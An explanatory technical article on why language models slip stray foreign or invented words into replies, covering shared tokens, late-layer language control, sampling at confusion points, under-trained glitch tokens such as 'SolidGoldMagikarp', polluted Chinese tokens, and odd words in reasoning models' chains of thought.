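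A shared token helps transfer knowledge between languages mainly when it means the same in both. For real English and Arabic, the ratio was 0.9%, and the dictionary method raised it to 12.6%. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that Arabic words shared tokens with unrelated English ones, the ratio dropped to 3.0%. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters brought no benefit.

Grammar seems to need fewer shared tokens than facts do to carry over from one language to another. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether a model can carry over the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun, as in "Dogs on the donkey play". Only the first language's text contained sentences that reveal the rule. When the two languages were both copies of English, those sentences raised accuracy in the second copy by 5.5 percentage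 points if the copies shared all their tokens, 5.8 if they shared just 1,000, and 0.8 if they shared none. These effects are small. Even the best of these models reached only about 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and the gain from German to English with full token sharing was 1.7 points.

Sharing tokens between languages can also cause confusion. *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023) compared four tokenisers on six languages, using models that fill in hidden words. One tokeniser gave each language its own vocabulary. Among the languages in Latin script, the model with separate vocabularies was the worst at transferring name recognition (49 points, against 55 to 60 for the others) but slightly the best at transferring part-of-speech labelling (42, against 38 to 41). The researchers point to words like "a", which is an article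 in English and a preposition in Spanish. The tokenisers also differed in how they split words, so sharing may not account for the whole gap.

Larger models also make mistakes with such words. Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, tested five multilingual models on words such as "gift", which means "poison" in German. The models often did worse than chance at telling the two meanings apart, apparently because they relied on the spelling.

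All of these experiments concern what a model learns or understands. Škrjanec and colleagues came closer to word choice by measuring how strongly their models expected a given word to come next. They used surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability, so a word with one bit less surprisal is twice as likely. Their test words included some that mean the same in Dutch and English, such as "winter", and some that do not, such as "brand", which is Dutch for "fire".

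When Dutch and English shared a token for a word spelled the same in both languages, the models predicted that word better than a comparable word that exists in only one of them. This was true whether the word had the same meaning in both languages, like "winter", or different meanings, like "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. The main reason was frequency, because a shared token appears in training text from both languages. The advantage mostly disappeared when the two languages had separate tokens for the word.

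The test was small, with 22 pairs of English sentences for words like "winter" and 32 pairs of Dutch ones for words like "brand". Still, it suggests that a Dutch reply might use "brand" slightly too often because the word is common in English, and that an English reply might similarly overuse words that other languages spell the same way. Readers would find these words familiar rather than foreign.

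## How a model keeps to one language, and how it slips

A good explanation for why an English recipe would contain the Arabic word for "low" is that models handle the meaning and the language of the next word partly separately, and finish choosing the language late. A model can then get the meaning right but choose the wrong language. Shared tokens do not explain this kind of error.

### Meaning in the middle, language near the end

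A language model is a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the layers pass along one long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it:

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + Aˡ + Fˡ

Here hˡ is the list after layer l. Aˡ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier words. Fˡ is the contribution of the layer's neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern of numbers at a strength that depends on the input. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list h by a stored list eᵢ for each token. The result, h·eᵢ, is the token's score, which the sampling formula turns into a probability.

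Because all the layers work on the same list, researchers can take it out partway and convert it into tokens as if the model had finished. Nie, Schmid and Schütze did this in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) with Llama3-8B, a model from Meta whose fine-tuning was mostly in English. They gave it questions in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. At every layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were in English and how many were in the question's language.

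English tokens dominated the early and middle layers, even when the model went on to answer correctly in Turkish. In those cases, Turkish tokens overtook the English ones in the last few layers, but this didn't happen when the model was about to slip into English.

The middle layers may hold something closer to a concept than to an English draft awaiting translation, with an English word as the nearest label because the model was trained mainly on English. In either case, the model switches to the reader's language only in the later layers. A model trained on a more even mix of languages might lean less towards English.

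An experiment that changes the language directly gives stronger evidence that meaning and language are separable. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2026) reports that a small number of entries in the list, at the same places from the intermediate layers to the last, govern the change of language. The researchers needed as few as 50 sentences to find these entries. By altering them, they switched the output to another language while preserving the content. If meaning and language were inseparable in the model, changing the language should have damaged the meaning too.

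The separation isn't complete, though. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) cites work in which some grammatical features appear universal while the processing of words and meanings looks more language-specific. Gaber and colleagues' small models barely carried facts from Arabic to English, so it isn't safe to assume that a model has one common store of knowledge available in every language. To misplace a word, the model needs only a representation of "low" that can lead to either the English or the Arabic word.

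*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) describes two separate failures that are consistent with this explanation. A model can answer wrongly in the language the user wanted, or correctly in another language. The Arabic word in the recipe looks like a one-word example of the second failure.

### A confusion point, step by step

Marchisio and colleagues introduced the term "confusion point" for the position where a token of the wrong language appears. *Language Confusion Gate* uses it in the broader sense introduced earlier, which also includes near misses.

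*Language Confusion Gate* gives the example of a Korean sentence about police officers entering a prison yard, in which the English word "yard" stands in place of the Korean one. A plausible sequence of events is this:

1. The Korean text so far calls for a word meaning "yard", and the middle layers represent that meaning.
2. The late layers raise the scores of Korean tokens, but not by enough. The English "yard" stays among the leading candidates.
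3. Top-k and top-p filtering remove the unlikely tokens and keep both words.
4. The software draws "yard".
5. The model now continues from a Korean sentence with one English word in it. The Korean context prevails, and the next token is the Korean particle that marks a destination, attached to "yard" as if it were a Korean noun.

Marchisio and colleagues studied the drawing stage by giving 15 Chinese prompts to Command R, a model from Cohere. Five of the replies contained English. The replies slipped into English at nine of 1,500 positions. At those nine, an average of 3.56 tokens remained after filtering, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. The entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, was 1.23 compared with 0.36. In one reply, the English word "called" was only the third most likely token but still had a 22% chance of being drawn. This suggests that a slip is most likely when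 several words would do, although nine cases are very few.

Qwen3-8B looked worse, with the wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of its confusion points, though a right-language token was in the top three at 99.29% of them. Both figures come from FLORES-NO-LATIN, a test set of English sentences for translation into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The researchers kept only sentences whose reference translation contained no Latin letters, so they could count any Latin letter in the model's translation as an error.

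That makes the errors easy to detect, but the model has the English original in its context while it writes, which presumably makes English words more likely. The figures may therefore not apply to English replies to English questions.

Part of the trouble lies in the final multiplication. The score of a token can be written as

h·eᵢ = ‖h‖ × ‖eᵢ‖ × cos(h, eᵢ)

where ‖h‖ and ‖eᵢ‖ are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, and the cosine measures how closely they point the same way. A token with a long arrow gets a higher score than an equally suitable token with a short one.

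Suppose that ‖h‖ is 50. An Arabic token's vector has length 1.0 and cosine 0.33 with h, and the vector of an English token with the same meaning has length 1.2 and cosine 0.30. The Arabic vector is closer in direction to h, but the Arabic token scores 16.5 and the English one scores 18. At temperature 1, that makes the English token about 4.5 times as likely (e¹·⁵). Dividing each score by the length of the token's vector gives the Arabic token the higher score, 16.5 against 15.

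*Language Confusion Gate* found differences of this kind. If length were unrelated to language, about 5% of each group's tokens would be among the longest 5% in the vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, the share was 10.7% for Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.6% for Latin-script tokens, and only 0.14% for tokens in all other scripts. This helps to explain why Chinese and English words turn up in Arabic text. As the paper acknowledges, it can't explain Chinese in English text, because both languages have many long tokens. The bias would make Arabic words less likely to appear in an English reply.

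A single token at a confusion point can determine whether the rest of a reply stays in the right language. Nie and colleagues found the first wrong-language token in each confused reply from Llama3-8B and replaced it with the token that a multilingual version of the same model would have written. The share of replies with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, averaged over 15 languages. In Italian it rose from 34% to 86%, and in Hindi from 8% to 37%. The original errors were mostly long slips into English, from which a model seldom returns to the right language on its own.

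### Failures in the last layers

To find the neurons involved, Nie and colleagues measured how much each one raised the probability of the wrong-language token w:

importance = log p(w | with the neuron) − log p(w | without it)

Llama3-8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each layer. The 300 most important for each slip were heavily concentrated in the last layers. That alone proves little, because neurons near the output have a more direct effect on every token, right or wrong. The researchers therefore switched off 100 neurons at a time, chosen in three different ways, and checked whether the model slipped less.

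| Neurons switched off | Lines in the right language, average of 14 languages |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| The 100 most often important in slips | 35.8% |
| The 100 with the highest total importance | 67.1% |
| The 100 whose importance fell most after multilingual training | 77.8% |

Switching off the neurons that most often ranked as important had no effect. Choosing neurons by comparing the model with its multilingual version, which rarely slips, worked best and more than doubled the share of correct lines. Accuracy on a test of logical inference fell only from 46.4% to 44.9%, so the edited neurons seem to matter more for language than for meaning.

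The edited model came within ten percentage points of the multilingual one in only four of the 14 languages (Portuguese, Chinese, Spanish and Italian), although the paper describes the edit as matching multilingual training for most languages. In Korean, the edited model wrote 40% of lines correctly, against 100% for the multilingual model. Some of the failure must come from outside those 100 neurons.

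This account is also hard to apply to the reports of April 2026. Llama3-8B stayed in English when it should have switched to another language, but ChatGPT inserted Arabic into text that was supposed to be in English. A failure to switch out of English can't explain the Arabic, although a failure elsewhere in the same late stage could.

### A rising signal for the wrong language

*SASFT* comes closer to the reported cases because it looked for stray Chinese in English, as well as in Arabic, Thai, French, Vietnamese and Portuguese. It tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and found some in every family. The paper illustrates the problem with English sentences containing the Chinese word for "systems", the Russian for "main" and the Korean for "important", each of which makes sense in context.

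The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's list of numbers as a combination of a few fixed directions, called features, chosen from a very large collection. To find a feature for Chinese, they took each feature's average strength on Chinese text and subtracted its average on text in other languages. The features with the largest difference are active almost only on Chinese text.

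They then lined up all the unwanted switches at the first Chinese token and found that, on average, the Chinese feature was already stronger at the token just before it than at earlier ones. The text at that point was still in the right language, so the feature was not simply responding to Chinese characters in the text.

To test whether the signal contributes to the switch, the researchers subtracted the Chinese feature, d, from the list, x, at the last layer:

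x′ = x − λd

The number λ sets how much of a feature is subtracted. Larger values of λ produced fewer switches to Chinese, while subtracting an English feature made little difference.

A token's score depends directly on the list at the last layer, so subtracting the Chinese direction there lowers the scores of Chinese tokens almost by definition. The result shows that the signal has an effect, but not why it rose. The rise before the switch is more informative. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents the same analysis again, so it isn't independent confirmation.

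*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a case study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives a different explanation for unwanted language switches. It identifies small groups of neurons that track the intended language, and describes two interacting processes, one that maintains the language and one that represents the reply's meaning across languages. Unwanted switches tend to happen when the second process becomes too influential and weakens the first.

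The two accounts are compatible up to a point. At temperature 1, the odds between a Chinese and an English token depend only on the difference between their scores:

p(Chinese) / p(English) = exp(z_Chinese − z_English)

A stronger Chinese signal and a weaker English one can therefore have the same effect on the output, but they suggest different repairs. Strengthening control of the intended language should help most if that control is too weak, while suppressing the intruding signal should work better if that signal is too strong. *SASFT* tried both in training and found that suppressing the unwanted language worked better. This favours the idea that the intruding signal is too strong, at least in the models it tested, but doesn't explain what made the signal rise.

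Other methods of finding the internal units that set the output language give broadly similar results. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* compares three methods in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and reports changing the language with all three. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that related languages share some neurons, and that progressively switching off one language's neurons reveals fallback mechanisms that select another language. A weakened signal for one language may therefore let a different one take over, which would help explain why a model sometimes slips into a language that nobody in the conversation has used.

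### Remedies as tests

If the explanation is right, researchers should be able to correct a word's language without changing its meaning. Most of the remedies they have tried are also tests of this prediction, some more stringent than others.

The simplest remedy is to mask the wrong tokens, which means removing them from the candidates before the next token is drawn. The filter in *Language Confusion Gate* is a small network that takes the model's final list of numbers and predicts which of four groups of tokens are acceptable next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. It masks tokens only when one from an unacceptable group could be drawn.

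With Qwen3-8B, it cut the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%. The translations' BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, stayed at 12.1. That is consistent with the model having had the right meaning all along, but it's weak evidence, because correcting one word in an eighth of the translations would hardly change the score.

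The filter's training targets were the model's own predictions, adjusted to remove the advantage of long tokens. The model's final list therefore usually contained the information about which language belonged there, even when the top-scoring token was wrong. Always taking the most probable token reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese only from 4.5% to 4.2%, and a warning in the prompt about language confusion did no better.

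The filter would not have stopped the Arabic words that users reported in April 2026. It never removes tokens in the "everything else" group, which includes Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi and Russian, because the researchers thought words from these languages would very rarely appear by mistake in text written in a widely used language.

Software can also adjust token scores without excluding any tokens. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) proposes boosting tokens as a remedy that needs no further training. Like masking, boosting acts at the end of the process. It can show that a suitable word was available, but it would work just as well if the layer explanation were wrong.

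Steering acts earlier, by shifting the model's internal numbers towards the intended language. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) found that a single direction in these numbers identified the language of a text 95% to 99% of the time in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. Steering along such directions reduced the divergence between the models' next-token predictions by up to 42%. This supports the idea that language has a compact representation of its own, but a smaller divergence does not necessarily mean fewer stray words.

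Fine-tuning (further training) allows a sharper test, because researchers can choose which part of the model to change. Tamo and colleagues changed only 3% to 5% of the parameters in Qwen-3-32B and Bloom-7.1B, all in layers they had identified as controlling language. The models then answered in the right language more than 98% of the time across six languages, almost the same rate as after training all the parameters. Such a small change should not have been enough if control of language were spread evenly through the network.

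*SASFT* takes its name from its own fine-tuning method, which adds a penalty to the usual training objective whenever the features of an unwanted language rise above their normal level:

total loss = usual loss + λ × (excess strength of the unwanted language's features)

The researchers tested the method on five models, three unwanted languages and two sizes of training set, making 30 cases. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced unwanted switching by more than half in 23 of them. In the best case, Korean in the smallest Qwen model, it eliminated the switches. In the weakest case, Korean in Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 0.57% to 0.46%.

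The researchers also tried a cruder method, training the models to give tokens of the unwanted language a lower probability whatever the cause. This helped in most cases, but acting on the internal features led to fewer slips in all 30. Acting on several late layers worked better than acting on one, and earlier layers were generally less useful on their own. The signal therefore seems to build up over several layers before it reaches the output, which rules out the idea that language enters only at the last step.

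Training a model to keep to one language can make it less accurate. One method shows the model pairs of whole replies, one in a single language and one with stray words, and trains it to prefer the first. In the tests for *Language Confusion Gate*, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on a multilingual knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3%. *TLPO* (2026), which proposes training on individual tokens instead, argues that rejecting a whole reply can also suppress the valid information in it.

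Training can also cause a model to slip into the wrong language. When Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned a base version of Command R on instructions in English only, the share of replies with every line in the user's language fell from 86% to 78%. With a mixture that was 10% multilingual, it rose to 98%. But among the replies that passed this line test, the share free of stray English words fell from 98.7% for the base model to 95.5% after the multilingual training, and to 93.4% after a further round based on people's preferences. Training that keeps whole lines in the right language may therefore make stray words more common.

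### How often models slip

The first systematic figures come from the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues published in 2024. It has 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. Some prompts are written in the language expected for the reply, while others are written in English and ask for a reply in another language. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | Every line right, user's own language | Every line right, other language requested | No stray English word, user's own language |
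|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 | 99.5 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 98.4 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 99.7 |

These results are now out of date, and the improvement from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 shows how quickly a developer can fix the worst of the problem. Even then, when an English prompt called for an English reply, every model tested passed the line test at least 98.5% of the time.

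*Language Confusion Gate* has newer figures, for models released in 2025, on the share of FLORES-NO-LATIN translations that contained at least one stray character.

| Model (2025) | Stray Chinese or Japanese | Stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
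| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

The percentages all fit a total of about 2,820 translations. If that number is right, GPT-5-Chat's 0.57% is 16 translations and Gemini's 0.04% is one, so small differences in the table mean little. The two tables also measure different tasks, so comparing them can't show a trend. Both suggest that the better commercial models slip in at most a small percentage of replies on straightforward tasks. With hundreds of millions of users, even that rate could regularly produce slips that people screenshot.

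### What the counts leave out

Neither table shows how often a Latin or Spanish word appears in an English reply. The last column of the 2024 table covers only replies in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian, and counts only English words found in a dictionary. The benchmark's word-level check for English replies detects only characters outside the Latin alphabet, so "et" in place of "and" would pass.

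"Stray Latin letters" in the 2025 table refers to the Latin script. GPT-5-Chat's 0.67% is probably mostly English words, since the model was translating from English.

Researchers count by script because identifying the language of single words is difficult. Marchisio and colleagues cite tests in which language models detected word-level switches with an F1 score of 79 to 86 out of 100, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They judged this too low for automatic scoring. Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms when stray words are rare. Suppose that one word in 10,000 in English replies is a stray foreign word in Latin script, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other words. In a million words, it would find 90 of the 100 stray ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be genuine,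 and someone would have to check them all.

Nothing in the mechanism suggests that Latin words are exempt. A late layer could rank "et" too high in an English sentence, just as it could an Arabic word. Latin makes up little of the training text, which might give it a weak signal, but it may also share neurons with French, Spanish and Italian, which are much more common there. Nobody appears to have tested which effect matters more. The remedies would not catch such words. *Language Confusion Gate* puts 94,666 of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary into a single Latin-script group, so its filter cannot allow "and" in an English reply while blocking "et".

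## Rarely trained tokens and invented words

A language model's vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appeared in its training data. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens. When a user's question contains one, the model may answer with an unrelated word.

### How a token misses its training

Engineers usually build the vocabulary from a fairly small sample of text, then train the model on a much larger collection. A string that was common in the sample gets its own token even if it hardly appears in the larger collection.

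Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several such tokens to their source in StarCoder2, a family of programming models whose makers published the tokeniser's data. One file repeated a long run of "Lorem ipsum" filler to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Another listed Wordle answers by dialect, which put the Swiss German "Ostschwizertütsch" into the vocabulary. A single document was enough because BPE counts every occurrence of a pair of pieces, even if they are all in the same document.

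For each token, a model stores one list of numbers for reading it and another, eᵢ, for computing its score. (Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same list for both.) The model learns useful values for the first list from training text that contains the token. Without such text, the values stay near where they started, or shrink if the developers use weight decay, which pulls the model's numbers slightly towards zero at every training step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, the values are less than 1% of their original size after 500,000 steps, and the layers above receive almost no signal from the token.

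The scoring list, by contrast, changes at every step. In the simplest form of training, the change is

Δeᵢ = η(yᵢ − pᵢ)h

where η is the step size, h is the model's final list at that position, and pᵢ is the probability it gave token i. The value of yᵢ is 1 if token i really came next and 0 if it didn't. For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every step moves eᵢ away from h. All the unused tokens drift the same way and end up with very low scores everywhere.

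A model is therefore very unlikely to output an under-trained token. These tokens cause trouble mainly when they appear in the input, so they are a poor explanation for a stray foreign word in a reply to a plain English question.

### "SolidGoldMagikarp"

The best-known case dates from early 2023. The string " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space, was a single token in the vocabulary shared by GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it appears to have been a Reddit username. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Cooper and Watkins reported a set of such tokens that caused a previously undocumented kind of failure in both models. The tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model, were unusually close to the average for the whole vocabulary.

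When asked to repeat the string, ChatGPT and a related model, text-davinci-003, very reliably answered "distribute" instead, according to the social media thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (February 2023). An earlier model, text-davinci-002, answered "disperse".

This may happen because tokens with long lists have a scoring advantage. To copy token i, a model should produce a final list pointing along eᵢ, but another token with a much longer list in a roughly similar direction can still score higher. This explanation for "distribute" is a conjecture, since GPT-3's weights are not public.

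A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, compared how often three open models could repeat the odd tokens, ordinary English words and nonsense strings.

| Model | Odd tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The last column shows that the models could copy meaningless text, presumably because the tokeniser splits it into short, familiar pieces. The strangeness of a name like SolidGoldMagikarp therefore can't be why they failed to copy it.

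EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes matching several of OpenAI's instruction-following models to their base models by the similar mistakes each pair made on these tokens. However, Cooper and Watkins found that many of the tokens gave different outputs from run to run even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and the result should not change. This would happen if the top tokens had nearly equal probabilities and rounding errors changed which one ranked first.

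GPT-4 made similar errors a few months later. Willison (2023), a programmer, collected examples in which it read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". He suggested that the token came from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Cooper and Watkins had found their tokens by exploring one vocabulary. Land and Bartolo turned the search into a procedure that works on any model with public weights:

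1. Remove tokens that a prompt cannot test, such as fragments of a character and entries that the tokeniser never produces from ordinary text.
2. Compute an indicator for each remaining token. If the model has separate reading lists, the indicator is the length of the token's reading list, and a short one is suspicious. If it uses one list for both purposes, the researchers average the lists of tokens known to be unused, which gives u, and compute 1 − cos(eᵢ, u). A value near 0 means that the token looks like an unused one.
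3. Take the most suspicious 2% and test them with three prompts that make almost any normal token easy to predict. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly, with many examples using the token itself. Another asks what the token means, in a format where the answer begins by quoting it. The third just repeats the token over and over.
4. Confirm the token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all three.

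Because OLMo is an open model, the researchers could compare the indicators with its training data, and the indicators closely matched how often each token occurred there. When the researchers ran the prompts on nearly the whole vocabulary, 92% of the tokens that failed were among the 2% already marked as suspicious.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed, of those tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
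| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 of 999 | ␣RandomRedditor |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 | ␣SolidGoldMagikarp |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built from its own training data | 10 of 993 | FFIRMED |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 | medscimonit |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 tokens | 32 of 639 | ␣Mediabestanden |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4's, extended | 462 of 2,540 | $PostalCodesNL |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | GPT-4's, extended | 2,047 of 2,968 | ␣ForCanBeConverted |

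The first four rows are good evidence that a mismatch between vocabulary and training data leaves some tokens rarely trained. GPT-J used GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it had three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but was not among GPT-2's confirmed tokens. GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary came from its own training data, had almost none, while OLMo, which reused GPT-NeoX's vocabulary, had many.

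In Llama 2, the confirmed tokens were mostly long non-English words, such as Dutch "Mediabestanden" ("media files"), Czech "Portály" ("portals") and Serbian "Расподела" ("distribution"). The model gave them less than a 1% chance even when the prompt called for nothing else, so they must be among the least likely foreign words to appear unasked, although each takes only one draw to print. Land and Bartolo caution that a model with a strong bias towards English may answer with a translation, and so fail the test on a word it has learned.

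To test models without public weights, the researchers asked them to put a list of "passwords" on separate lines without changing any of them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the known problem strings wrong. Some could not tell their wrong version from the original, and others fell into repetition. The repetition resembles the reported loops over the Russian word *polupozvonok*, although nobody has shown that an under-trained token caused those loops. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 also got some strings wrong, but none of those tried caused errors in Claude 3, which appears to use a different tokeniser.

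### Newer vocabularies

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports that glitch tokens still occur in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every token in several open models, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, 17.2% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 11.9% of Qwen3.8's are glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1% to 1%, but the difference doesn't show that models have become worse, because counting characters is much harder than repeating a word, and a model can fail at it even with a token that appeared many times in its training data.

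Their example of an everyday failure is "fortawesome", which is a single token. The model describes it as a game about building forts. When the name is written "fort awesome", the model correctly describes a library of icons.

Tang and colleagues then changed how the tokeniser splits the problem strings, without changing the text or the model. Undoing the last merge fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Qwen3.8. It also damaged normal words. For example, without the glitch token "rastructure", the tokeniser could no longer build "Infrastructure". Choosing the best split for each token separately fixed 85% on average across ten models. Since the letters stayed the same, the fault must often lie in the token rather than the string. Part of the gain may simply come from shorter pieces, which make spelling and counting easier.

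### Polluted Chinese tokens

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a panel of experts labelled GPT-4o's Chinese tokens of three or more characters and classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 concerned online gambling and 219 pornography. The category is broad, since the rest included phrases such as "watch online". GPT-4's vocabulary had no such tokens and DeepSeek's had 17 (0.17%), although software, not the panel, labelled DeepSeek's tokens.

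The researchers asked OpenAI's models to explain and to repeat both kinds of token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Explain, normal | Explain, polluted | Repeat, normal | Repeat, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

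GPT-4 Turbo serves as a control. It repeated all of the same phrases, because its older vocabulary splits each one into several ordinary tokens. The phrases are somewhat harder to explain, but that accounts for only part of the drop in the newer models.

These tokens may not be under-trained in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues assume that the phrases were common in the initial training text, where they clustered on spam pages, but absent from the later training that teaches a model to answer questions. This would explain why a polluted phrase in the question often led to other polluted phrases in the answer. Their direct evidence is slight, consisting of a news page from a public data set with gambling phrases packed in at the top and bottom.

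They also estimated that pages mentioning one Japanese adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into a public data set at that rate, her name became token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946. But token numbers reflect the sample used to build the vocabulary, and OpenAI may have filtered the model's training text differently.

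*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) separates glitch tokens, which occur too rarely in training, from groups of unwanted words that seem to have left a strong trace in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B because they occurred too often. A model can readily produce words that were too frequent in its training data, so overexposure would better explain the Chinese gambling expressions that Pinheiro saw in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI kept the same token vocabulary for GPT-5. Nobody appears to have tested the connection.

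### Words that belong to no language

A model cannot misspell a word that it writes as a single token, because a token always prints the same letters. But it can invent a word by joining tokens that are each plausible after the one before. For example, it can produce the non-word "strictively" by joining "strict" and "ively", which both occur in English words.

Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones, has produced invented words in its notification summaries. In May 2026, *Nitko ne zna zašto*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal, relayed Reddit users' reports of "strictively", "flemulation", "tranqued" and "imbixtent", the last of which had appeared three times. The words appeared in several apps, most often in the weather app. In July, staff at IBM (2026) described getting "Imbixtent light rain for the hour" on one of their own phones, and found a Reddit user who had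 received the same phrase. The intended word was probably "intermittent".

IBM and the technology site Lifehacker offer different conjectures, neither with a test. In the explanation IBM calls the "most likely culprit", the prediction sometimes goes wrong because such summaries typically come from a small model on the phone, with less computing power than a model in a data centre, and because notification text is often cut short. Lifehacker's theory, as relayed by tportal, is that the model makes up an ending when it can't shorten the original phrase.

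The repetition of "imbixtent" is a better clue than either. If the word needed two unlucky draws, each with a chance of one in a thousand, it would appear about once in a million attempts, and other random misspellings would be just as common. Several people got the same word, which suggests that the model gives it a high probability for that forecast. Weather apps send the same stock sentences to many phones, so the same input could keep producing the same error. The repetition doesn't explain why those pieces are so probable.

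Invented words can have other causes. In 2024, faulty arithmetic led ChatGPT to produce "clickies". The image generator DALL-E 2 also printed made-up words inside its pictures.

### Telling these failures from language confusion

The Arabic word for "low" in a recipe has the right meaning but is in the wrong language. By contrast, "distribute" is an English word unrelated to "SolidGoldMagikarp", and "imbixtent" has no meaning. A failure caused by an under-trained token also needs a trigger in the text the model reads, and a small change to that trigger, such as the space in "fort awesome", can prevent the failure. The users who reported Arabic words in April 2026 had written only in English, and no such trigger is known.

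Repeating the prompt helps to find the cause. An under-trained token tends to fail every time, whereas a foreign word picked by chance during sampling will usually be gone on the second attempt. But a foreign word will often come back too if the model ranks it first, as Qwen3-8B did at more than half of its confusion points. In that case, the word's meaning is a better guide to the cause than repetition.

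## Odd words in the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning

A model's chain of thought can be worded much more oddly than its answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fills parts of its chain of thought on science questions with the words "marinade", "overshadow" and "illusions". These are ordinary English words, so the model hasn't switched languages, and nothing suggests that they were too rare in its training data. The suspected cause is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and developers reward it for success.

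### Rewarding only the answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem that has a known answer, and software checks the final answer. Nobody grades the chain of thought. A common method, GRPO, generates a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one a value:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is 1 if attempt i reached the right answer and 0 if it didn't, r̄ is the average reward for the group, and s is the spread of the rewards. Training then makes every token in an attempt more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Every token gets the same A, whether or not it contributed to the reasoning.

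Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so the mean reward r̄ is 0.25. If we leave out s, which only scales the result, each right attempt has a value of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If the word "marinade" appears once in both right attempts and once in three of the six wrong ones, its total is 1.5 − 0.75 = +0.75, and training makes it more common. If it appears once in all eight, its total is zero.

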